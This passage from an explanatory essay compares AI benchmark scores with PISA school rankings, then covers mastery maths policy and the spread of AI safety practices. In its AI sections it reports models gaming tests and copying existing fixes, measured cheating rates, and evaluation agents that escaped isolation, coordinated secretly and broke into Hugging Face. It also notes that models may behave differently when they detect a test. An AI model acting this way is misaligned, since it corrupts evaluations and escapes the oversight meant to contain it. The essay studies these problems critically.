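*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies entered several unreleased versions of a model under made-up names and published the score of only one. In early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard, while Google had ten and academic laboratories had none.

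Picking the best of many attempts inflates a score, but the two sides disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation in one place as showing a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and in another as showing about 50 points from 20. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. LMArena's own simulation gave about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and the bias shrinks further as new votes arrive. If the versions differ only by luck, LMArena's figure is more plausible. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about six points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score roughly 14 points too high.

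Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a difference. But four other models ranked between the two copies, and a customer who looked only at ranks would have thought one copy was clearly better. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

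LMArena sees nothing wrong with choosing a version that is better. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". This is a good defence if the public gets the version that received the score.

A higher benchmark score did not mean a better model in the case of Llama 4. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for its Maverick model, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the version on the leaderboard differed from the one they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked 32nd, though the gaps between many models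 were small. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

Popular models also receive more of the visitors' questions, which companies can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI judge, so the result is little evidence of how human voters would judge the model.

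Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. Still, LMArena accepted part of the criticism. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is harder to detect than selective reporting because companies rarely publish their training data. One way to look for it is to rebuild a benchmark with new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 similar problems without using AI, and called the new set GSM1k.

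The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the new one. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In another check, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the old questions word for word also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised some of those questions. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even models with inflated scores could reason. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

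*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for more direct evidence in four Chinese base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval, in one case including the misspelling "examble".

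The researchers then recalculated the average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every question a model had recited as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with recited questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, but the adjusted score is too harsh to be a measure of its ability, because a model can memorise a question that it could also have solved. ERNIE recited 80.1% of GSM8K, and its score there fell from 91% to 17% because the adjustment gave no credit for recited questions. It got about 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the others. If the others were new to it, memorisation had added only a few points to its original score. They may not have been new, since the researchers counted a question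 as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers finished models. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark from May 2026, and a newer test, MaxxBench, uses 89 of its tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68%. Some of the drop could be because the changed tasks were harder.

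Kimi also seemed to have learned rules that its instructions didn't include. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without specifying how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden marking program checked. Kimi could have learned typical ranges from music textbooks, so a comparison with the previous version is more convincing. While solving tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in nine of 63 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in only one.

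### Two coding tests that OpenAI abandoned

In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. The benchmark consists of 500 real software bugs, and a model solves one if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The bugs came from public code, so the answers were already online.

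Many tasks were also faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If none of the flawed tasks could be passed fairly, the highest fair score on the 500-task benchmark would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one included the missing detail, recalled from the software's release notes.

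OpenAI recommended a harder coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so models must have passed some of them, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or because the models guessed correctly or had memorized the answers.

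Lenient tests had inflated scores on the older benchmark too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to half of SWE-bench Verified and found that about one in five AI repairs that had passed the original tests was wrong. The top five systems lost an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use because it sells models that compete on them, but its first evidence of contamination came from its own model. CAISI still used SWE-bench Verified in its May report on DeepSeek V4, despite OpenAI's advice.

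A large gap between a model's scores on two tests may reflect a difference in difficulty rather than an inflated score. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. But DeepSWE is a harder test, and nobody matched its tasks to SWE-Bench Pro's as Zhang and colleagues matched their arithmetic problems, so the comparison can't show how much of the 39% was inflated, if any.

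### What hard tests leave out

A score can mislead even without leaks, because most benchmarks for leading models use hard questions and reward a single right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are divided into 136 groups of four. The questions in each group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

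On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get every answer right if it answered all four questions in a group four times each. The average for the top five was 85.8%.

Some of this fall is simple arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes were random, it would have about a 70% chance (0.978^16) of getting 16 answers in a row right. Its actual result was 92.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A company could work around such failures once it found them. Random failures are harder to plan for, and they accounted for roughly half of the shortfall across the 18 models.

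About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. People found counting among the easiest tasks and logical deduction the hardest, while the models hardly ever failed at deduction. This makes AI scores easy to misread, because someone who sees that a model can solve difficult logic problems may assume that it can also count the mugs in a picture, as nearly any person who can solve such problems could.

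The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models got wrong. This selection may also have affected the ranking. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, warn that a test built from certain models' failures disadvantages those models. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and OpenAI's newer models took three of the top four places. Those OpenAI models may well be the most reliable, but newer Google and Anthropic models could also have inherited weaknesses that the exam was built to find.

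People also did less well against the models than the exam's name suggests. One person answering once got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the top models' scores. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer four versions four times each.

Exams of this kind don't show what happens when people use AI at work. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that benchmarks measure a system's immediate output but not how people interpret it and act on it. A model that misreads one chart in 50 might do little harm in an office where someone checks the figures, but a lot in one where staff have stopped checking because the model is usually right.

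### Passing without doing the task

Contamination happens before a test begins, but models that can search the web and run programs can also cheat during it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of the coding company Cursor describes using an AI agent to review how models had solved SWE-bench Pro tasks. He reports that in 63% of the tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had found the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and most of the internet.

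Suppose a model solves 80 out of 100 tasks but looks up the answers to 50 of them. It solved 30 by itself and might have solved many of the other 50 without looking them up, so the number it could solve unaided is somewhere between 30 and 80. The score doesn't show whether the model could fix a bug that nobody had fixed before. Searching for an existing fix is still good practice for a programmer, and an employer might want a model to do the same.

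The security startup Gray Swan now measures how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) covered 25 scenarios and found very large differences.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

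The cheating rates of Google's two models differ by almost 55 points, so models from the same company can behave very differently. These rates also depend on the 25 scenarios, and a model that rarely cheated in them might cheat more often under different rules. Even so, the raw scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would not be directly comparable on any test that leaves room for cheating, because cheating could raise one model's score much more than the other's.

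In the most extreme known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

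This comes close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial failure, except that the agents did not yet know the measure and went looking for it. The scores from such an evaluation are unreliable, but the break-in was strong evidence of the ability the evaluation was meant to test. It also exposed a safety problem that the scores alone might not have shown.

### When a safety score measures ability

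Eriksson and colleagues cited research showing that safety scores often rise with general ability. The main study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), combined dozens of models' scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, much as a country AI index combines its indicators. It used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to set the weights so that the capability score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about three quarters. The study then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed the capability score.

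Capability had a correlation of around 0.8 with scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Both tests partly reward knowledge, so a company could raise its scores just by building a larger model. Some measures of bias and of resistance to misuse followed capability much less closely. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models were rated less safe because they also know more about weapons.

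The choice of formula can decide which kind of test a benchmark becomes. Consider calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are

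0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

A model can get a much better Brier score only because it knows more answers. *Safetywashing* found that Brier scores correlated very strongly with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated only weakly with it.

A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models really repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect on safety scores. But to learn whether safety work helps, researchers need tests whose scores do not rise automatically with capability.

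*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. A model that sincerely believes something false is inaccurate but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, a difference that an ordinary truthfulness test would have hidden.

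Gray Swan's results could suggest that cheating becomes rarer as models improve, since some of the most capable models had the lowest rates. But Jain argues that smarter models are getting better at finding ways to cheat on coding tests. Comparing a few models from different companies can't settle the question, because each company trains its models differently.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a reassuring score may only show how a model behaves when it detects a test.

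### Evidence that the gains are real

AI has still become far more capable, and benchmarks did indicate this in advance. Leaked answers can't explain the gains in mathematics, because AI systems are now solving problems that had no known answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Kelly and colleagues, who designed an exam to catch AI making silly mistakes, begin their paper by acknowledging AI-assisted progress on the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

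These results support the rise in mathematics scores, much as NAEP supported part of the gains in Texas. But companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom mention the ones they fail to solve, so the results show how good AI can be at its best but not how often it succeeds. A model that proves a famous theorem on its hundredth attempt could still be too unreliable to mark homework.

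Indexes that combine many tests also show steady progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models on one scale using a method similar to PISA's. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high.

Merging benchmarks into one index reduces the effect of errors that affect only one test. If a leak adds 20 points to one benchmark out of 20, a simple average rises by only one point. But merging helps little when the same problem affects many tests. The ERNIE scores were an average of 20 benchmarks, and the model still came first until the researchers removed the credit for recited questions. An index is more trustworthy when its tests come from different organisations and cover different kinds of work, including some too new to have leaked.

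### Which scores deserve trust

Benchmarks distinguish strong models from weak ones more reliably than they rank the leading models. Testing with GSM1k revealed score inflation of up to 8%. That is larger than many of the gaps between leading models, so it could easily change their order on a leaderboard, but it could not make a model that knew no arithmetic look competent. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined whether 60 benchmarks could still reliably separate the best models, given the uncertainty in their scores. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) reports that 29 of them were highly or very highly saturated, meaning that they mostly could not separate those models reliably. A benchmark's age strongly predicted saturation, and keeping its questions secret had little effect.

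A customer or minister comparing two leading models should therefore give little weight to a two-point lead on an old public test, especially if the company that benefits ran the test itself. A 20-point lead on new tasks is much better evidence, if an outside evaluator tested the version on sale and checked how the model got its answers. For routine work, the share of tasks that a model gets right every time matters more than its best performance.

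In tests of ability, a success is also stronger evidence than a failure. A model has shown that it has an ability when it solves a new problem without help and a computer can check the answer, whereas a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. In tests of behaviour, a bad score deserves more confidence than a good one. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% cheating rate proves that it cheats, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is weaker evidence that it would behave well outside those 25 scenarios. A bad safety score deserves even more confidence when the company that publishes it would have preferred a better result.

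## Does copying the top scorers work?

A minister with an accurate league table knows which countries do well, but not why. Policymakers who borrow from other countries infer that if a high-scoring country does X, their own country should do X too. Nick Gibb, then England's schools minister, described this approach in the Department for Education's *Education in the media* (2019): "We have looked towards the best education systems in the world". The inference can go wrong in several places, even though it sounds like common sense.

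### From a high score to a policy

The top scorer may be an unusual case. Shanghai came first in the 2009 and 2012 rounds of PISA, but a minister who compared it with England was comparing a rich city with a whole country. Loveless (2014) pointed out that Shanghai was China's wealthiest and most educated province and the only one on the mainland that officially took part. China's household registration system, the hukou, also limited rural migrants' access to the city's schools.

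Visitors to top-scoring countries also rarely check whether low scorers do the same things. Suppose that nine of the ten highest-scoring countries teach mathematics to the whole class at once, and so do 27 of the 30 lowest-scoring countries. The practice can't explain the difference in scores, because 90% of each group uses it. A visitor who saw only the top ten could mistake it for a cause of their success.

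Finally, X may work only alongside other things that country A has. Yariv Feniger and Adam Lefstein tested this with PISA data in *How not to reason with PISA data* (2014). If schools explain Shanghai's scores, Chinese immigrants who attend schools in Australia and New Zealand should score like their classmates. In the 2009 round, the immigrants' mathematics scores were closer to those of pupils in Shanghai than to those of their classmates.

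Some of those immigrants may have started school in China. John Jerrim, an education researcher, avoided this problem by studying pupils of East Asian heritage who were born in Australia. In The Conversation's *How East Asian children get so far ahead of their classmates*, he reports that they averaged 605 points in mathematics in 2012, compared with 573 for Singapore, although they had attended Australian schools. The schools their parents chose accounted for about half of their lead over pupils with Australian parents. Private tuition and a stronger work ethic explained part of the rest.

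These results make it risky to credit a country's whole score to its teaching methods, though they don't prove that East Asian schools are ordinary, because families who emigrate are not typical of the countries they leave. Pasi Sahlberg, a Finnish education expert who has worked in schools in Singapore, Japan and China, told Richards, in *The countries showing Australia a way out of its 'miserable' classroom situation*, that 80% to 100% of children in the top-scoring Asian systems have lessons after school. He thinks the social harm is huge. A government can adopt another country's textbooks much more easily than it can reproduce this after-school study.

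### England borrows from Singapore and Shanghai

England's attempt to copy East Asian mathematics teaching is unusually informative because researchers measured the results. *The mathematics teacher exchange and 'mastery' in England* describes the approach, known as "mastery", as central to English policy and traces it to East Asian success in international tests.

One version, Mathematics Mastery, came from Ark, an education charity that runs schools. Ark cited the UK's 26th place in PISA mathematics and the example of Shanghai and Singapore. Pupils study fewer topics in more depth, and nearly all pupils move through the material at the same pace. Teachers often use objects and pictures.

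The name of Ark's programme, Mathematics Mastery, made the evidence for it look stronger than it was. Earlier research credited "mastery learning" with very large gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. But *Mathematics Mastery Primary Evaluation Report* (Vignoles, Jerrim and Cowan, 2015) explains that those programmes usually required pupils to pass a test, typically with about 80% right, before moving on. Ark's programme did not, and most of the earlier studies were American and decades old.

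Vignoles and colleagues randomly assigned 90 primary schools either to start the programme or to carry on as usual for a year, then tested pupils aged five and six. A second trial covered pupils aged 11 and 12. STEM Learning's *Mathematics Mastery* (2015) reports a small gain in the second trial, as in the first, but the evaluators could not rule out chance in either.

Schools Week reported that the two trials, when pooled, showed a gain of 0.073 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. In The Conversation's *East Asian maths teaching method boosts English children's progress by a month*, Jerrim compared this to a pupil moving from 50th to 47th in a class ranked from 1 to 100. If the gain carried over fully to PISA, it would add about 7 points, less than a tenth of the gap between the UK and Singapore in 2012.

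Even that figure is open to doubt. The evaluators lost 18% of pupils in the primary trial and 23% in the secondary one, based on the enrolment figures in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Ark Mathematics Mastery*. Stephen Gorard, an education researcher, argued in a comment on the Schools Week article that these losses could easily explain such a small effect. Dylan Wiliam, another researcher, replied that schools have to choose something, and that on this evidence the programme was worth a try. It cost primary schools about £131 per pupil in the first year, so a small gain could still be good value.

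Ark initially multiplied the one-year gains and suggested that pupils could be more than a year and a half ahead by the age of 16, which would halve the gap with the top-scoring countries. It later amended the claim, and longer-run data now allow a partial check. *Mathematics Mastery evaluation, Key Stage 2, 2018-19* (Plaister and Thomson, 2021) compared 11-year-olds in programme schools with those in similar schools. By then some schools had been in the programme for about six years. If a gain of 0.10 had built up every year, the difference would have been about 0.6. The actual difference was 0.00 in 2018 and 0.03 in 2019.

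| Evaluation | Age of pupils | Schools | Effect in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Mastery, primary trial | 5–6 | 83, including controls | +0.10 | No |
| Mathematics Mastery, secondary trial | 11–12 | 44, including controls | +0.06 | No |
| Mathematics Mastery, 2018 | 11 | 22 | 0.00 | No |
| Mathematics Mastery, 2019 | 11 | 63 | +0.03 | No |
| Mathematics Mastery, 2018 | 16 | 25 | +0.04 | No |
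| Mathematics Mastery, 2019 | 16 | 31 | +0.06 | Yes |
| Shanghai exchange, 2017 | 11 | 33 | −0.02 | No |

The companion report, *Mathematics Mastery evaluation, GCSE attainment, 2018-19*, contains the only significant result for a single year group, an effect of about an eighth of a grade in the national exam at 16. These later comparisons were not randomised, and they include every school that signed up, whether or not it followed the programme. Some comparison schools had probably adopted similar methods, because the government was promoting them nationally. That would make the programme look less effective than it was.

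### The Shanghai exchange

The government's own scheme sent English primary teachers to Shanghai for a week and brought Chinese teachers to England for two. It began with 48 schools in 2014–15, before results from the Mathematics Mastery trials were published. Boylan, Wolstenholme and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematics Teacher Exchange*, compared 33 of those schools with 556 similar ones and found no evidence of gains at age seven or 11.

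Results varied widely around the average. In 2017, five of the 33 schools were at least 0.45 standard deviations ahead of their matched schools at age 11, and two were at least that far behind. A delegation that visited only the best five would have concluded that the approach worked.

Supporters pointed to twelve of the schools that had adopted the methods most fully. In 2017 these were 0.31 standard deviations ahead on one measure, the share of seven-year-olds who exceeded the expected standard. This is the best result in the English record, and the Department for Education emphasised it. But teachers assessed the seven-year-olds themselves, and may have hoped to see their new methods succeed. The schools had also been slightly ahead before the exchange, though that gap could have been chance. A school that carries out a difficult reform thoroughly may also be well run in other ways. Among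 the nine schools that had adopted the methods most fully for older pupils, Boylan and colleagues found no significant gain at age 11.

It is fair to object that 11-year-olds in 2017 had spent most of their school years under the old methods. Boylan and colleagues found no evidence that would justify changing the whole system, though they did not conclude that mastery cannot work. The government had gone ahead without such evidence. Staufenberg's *Shanghai maths teacher exchange failed to boost KS2 outcomes, DfE report finds* reports that the government had allocated £76 million to mastery teaching and promised to reach 11,000 schools by 2023. Gibb defended the exchange by citing a "marked increase" in the number of primary schools that taught whole classes together. That increase proves schools had copied Shanghai but does not show whether their pupils had learned more mathematics.

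### Finland's rise and fall

Finland was the model before Shanghai. It came first in reading in 2000, and foreign visitors credited its comprehensive schools, well-qualified teachers and lack of national testing. A comparison with Norway would have helped test these explanations. Norway also had comprehensive schools and no national tests at the time, but its pupils scored 505 in reading, 41 points below Finland's. Well-qualified teachers remain a possible explanation, since Finland required teachers to have a master's degree and Norway did not.

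Timing is another problem. Finland gave schools much of their freedom in the early 1990s, when it abolished school inspections and loosened the national curriculum. The 15-year-olds tested in 2000 had started school around then, with teachers who had trained and worked under the older, more centralised system. The economist Gabriel Heller Sahlgren argued in 2015 that visitors had therefore credited the new policies with results that the old ones had produced.

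Finland's mathematics score then fell from 548 in 2006 to 484 in 2022, a loss of more than three years of learning by Schleicher's conversion. By 2025 Finland was no longer among the top ten in reading. Most of what the visitors had admired was still in place, so those policies were evidently not enough to keep Finland at the top. The falling scores don't show that the policies caused the decline, because scores also dropped in many countries with quite different schools, though usually by less.

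### Australia looks to England

In September 2026, Australia's education minister, Jason Clare, held England up as the model. In *PISA results show why the reforms we are rolling out are so important*, he justified his reforms by citing the UK's rise of three places in reading, four in mathematics and seven in science. England had required schools to teach phonics, the link between letters and sounds, since 2006, and had checked every six-year-old's phonics since 2012. "Today's results show the impact of this," he wrote. Australia was introducing the same check, along with a numeracy check and a new mathematics curriculum.

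The reading results don't support that claim. The UK scored 494 in both 2022 and 2025, so its rank rose because other countries' scores fell. English pupils tested in 2022 had already taken the phonics check at primary school, so the check can't explain a rise since then. In 2018, when the tested pupils were too old to have taken it, the UK scored 504. Phonics may have protected English pupils from a steeper decline, but the ranks can't show that. England's government was less impressed than Clare. It said that high ranks should not mask a lack of progress over the past decade, according to Tes' *DfE hails ‘strong’ Pisa results, but makes case for change* (2026).

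Phonics may still be a good choice for Australia, for reasons that have little to do with PISA. In a 2018 study, the economists Stephen Machin, Sandra McNally and Martina Viarengo compared parts of England that received phonics training at different times. They found clear gains at ages five and seven. By 11 the average gain had disappeared, but the children most likely to struggle with reading still benefited. Their study is much better evidence than a change of rank because it compares similar children with and without the policy. Clare also mentions Australian schools that had improved after adopting phonics early, which would be more relevant than England's rank, but he gives no figures.

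Australia's planned mathematics reform borrows from Singapore and Shanghai by way of England. Clare cites England's 2014 curriculum as a precedent, and England's national centre for mathematics teaching says that curriculum reflects the systems of East and South-East Asia. The measured gains from mastery teaching in England were small.

### What governments and companies copied in AI

AI companies copy top-scoring models. After OpenAI's o1 did very well on mathematics and coding tests in September 2024, rivals tried to reproduce its step-by-step reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores. DeepSeek could run its own model on the same tests and keep adjusting its methods until they worked, which no education ministry can do.

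The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations tend to imitate one another when they are unsure what works, partly because a familiar form looks legitimate. Their account describes most of the copying of AI safety practices better than the PISA inference does.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. Japan launched one three months later, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada had followed by the end of 2024. There was no league table of institutes, and the British one had hardly any track record when Japan acted. Alarm and excitement about ChatGPT probably played a part, as did governments' wish for something to announce at a series of summits. An institute also gave a country a seat in the Network. These reasons are much like the ones officials gave for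 joining PISA.

An AI institute does not gain another's abilities by copying its name. Britain set aside £100 million for its institute's predecessor, while the US Congress initially allotted up to $10 million to the American institute. A country that wants to match what Britain's institute can now do in cybersecurity testing would need to copy its budget, staff and access to unreleased models.

Company safety frameworks spread in a similar way. Anthropic published one in September 2023, loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish such frameworks. The first AI Safety Index appeared only in December 2024, so companies cannot have adopted these early frameworks to earn a good grade on it. They were more likely responding to government pressure and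 the fear of looking less responsible than a rival.

Companies can copy weaker promises too. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies may also have copied each other when they later retreated from pledges to pause, since a promise is easier to abandon once a competitor has done so, though each company may have had its own reasons.

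The state laws are the clearest case of copying a policy before its results are known. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. New York had therefore adopted California's approach before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and anyone could see how it worked. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, when SB 53 had been in effect for seven months, and added independent audits. Lawmakers had a practical reason to stay close to California, because companies had complained about having to follow different rules in every state.

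The Network's guidance on testing has a similar history. According to NIST, it drew on CAISI's draft about automated benchmarks. The draft was detailed and available, and it came from the government of the country with the most leading AI companies, but it had no score to support it.

The usual mistake with PISA, crediting a high score to the wrong policy, hardly arises in AI safety. The more basic problem is that others adopted the practices before anyone had measured whether they worked. This doesn't make the copying foolish, because a government that decided in 2023 to wait for good evidence on AI safety would still not have it, and the models would have kept improving.

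### Common rules and common blind spots

Common rules let a company prepare one framework instead of several, and let a small country start from tests that a larger one has paid for. They also let outsiders compare results, which was the purpose of the Network.

The danger is that everyone may miss the same thing. Suppose five institutes test a model with their own methods, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

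0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

Now suppose they adopt a better common method. It has a 5% chance of a blind spot that hides the danger from everyone, and otherwise each institute has only a 10% chance of missing it. Any one institute now misses the danger 14.5% of the time, so each has improved. But the chance that all five miss it has risen to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

That is more than 150 times as high. The real contrast would be smaller, because institutes that read the same research would share some mistakes even without a common method. The example also assumes that one warning is enough to make a company act. If companies ignore a lone institute whose methods nobody else recognises, five comparable results could do more good than one correct warning.

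Frameworks have the same weakness. Most early ones focused on a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on what a model might do after release. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Copying rivals' release rules would not necessarily have made a company better prepared for that.

These arguments favour common rules for reporting, because differences there mostly create paperwork. They also favour some variety in how evaluators look for danger. Illinois's audits are useful partly because they differ from California's approach. If the audits uncover problems that companies had not reported, other states will have a better reason to copy Illinois than Illinois had to copy California.

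### How to tell whether a borrowed safety practice works

Counting institutes, frameworks or laws would repeat Gibb's mistake of measuring how many people copied a practice. A better test would follow the design of the English trials. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not.

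Governments could use planted dangers like this one to test a borrowed method. They would give evaluators a set of models, some of them harmless, and decide at random who used the borrowed method and who kept their own. They would compare how many dangers each group found and how many false alarms it raised. The test would need to be large, because luck could explain why one group found 15 of 20 planted dangers and the other found 10, but would be unlikely to explain 75 of 100 against 50 of 100. Planted dangers may also be easier to find than real ones, so a borrowed method would need to pass this test, but passing would not be enough to show that it finds real dangers.

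Laws are harder to test because the leading companies operate in every state. A developer that changes its procedures for California will probably change them in Texas too, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The number of incidents companies report is also a poor measure, since it could rise because AI became more dangerous or because companies became more honest. Researchers could instead track serious incidents discovered by journalists, customers or other outsiders, and check what share the company had already reported. If that share rose after the laws took effect, and rose most for the kinds of incident they cover, other governments would have a reason beyond California's reputation to copy the laws.

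## How far the evidence from schools applies to AI

AI tests differ from school tests in ways that change how strongly they influence people and how badly they distort the work. The verdicts in this table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Feature | PISA | AI tests | Steering in AI | Distortion in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What takes the test | A new sample of pupils each round | A product its maker can train on the test | Stronger | Worse |
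| Who gains from a good score | Ministers, but not pupils | The company that builds the model | Stronger | Worse |
| How many are compared | 91 countries and economies | A handful of leading companies | Stronger between rivals, weaker if all retreat | Probably worse |
| How long the test lasts | Decades on one scale | Often months | Weaker | Fewer leaks, but no long trends |
| Effect of publishing results | Embarrassment | Possible help to attackers | Weaker | Worse, if secrecy prevents checks |

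A pupil who sat PISA at 15 will be too old for the next round, so any coaching has to start again with new pupils, whereas an AI model keeps what it has learned and its maker can copy it to every customer. A ministry also can't drill the few thousand pupils who will take the test, because it doesn't know who they are. An AI company has only one model to prepare, which makes it more like Kentucky's teachers, who could prepare their own pupils for the state test.

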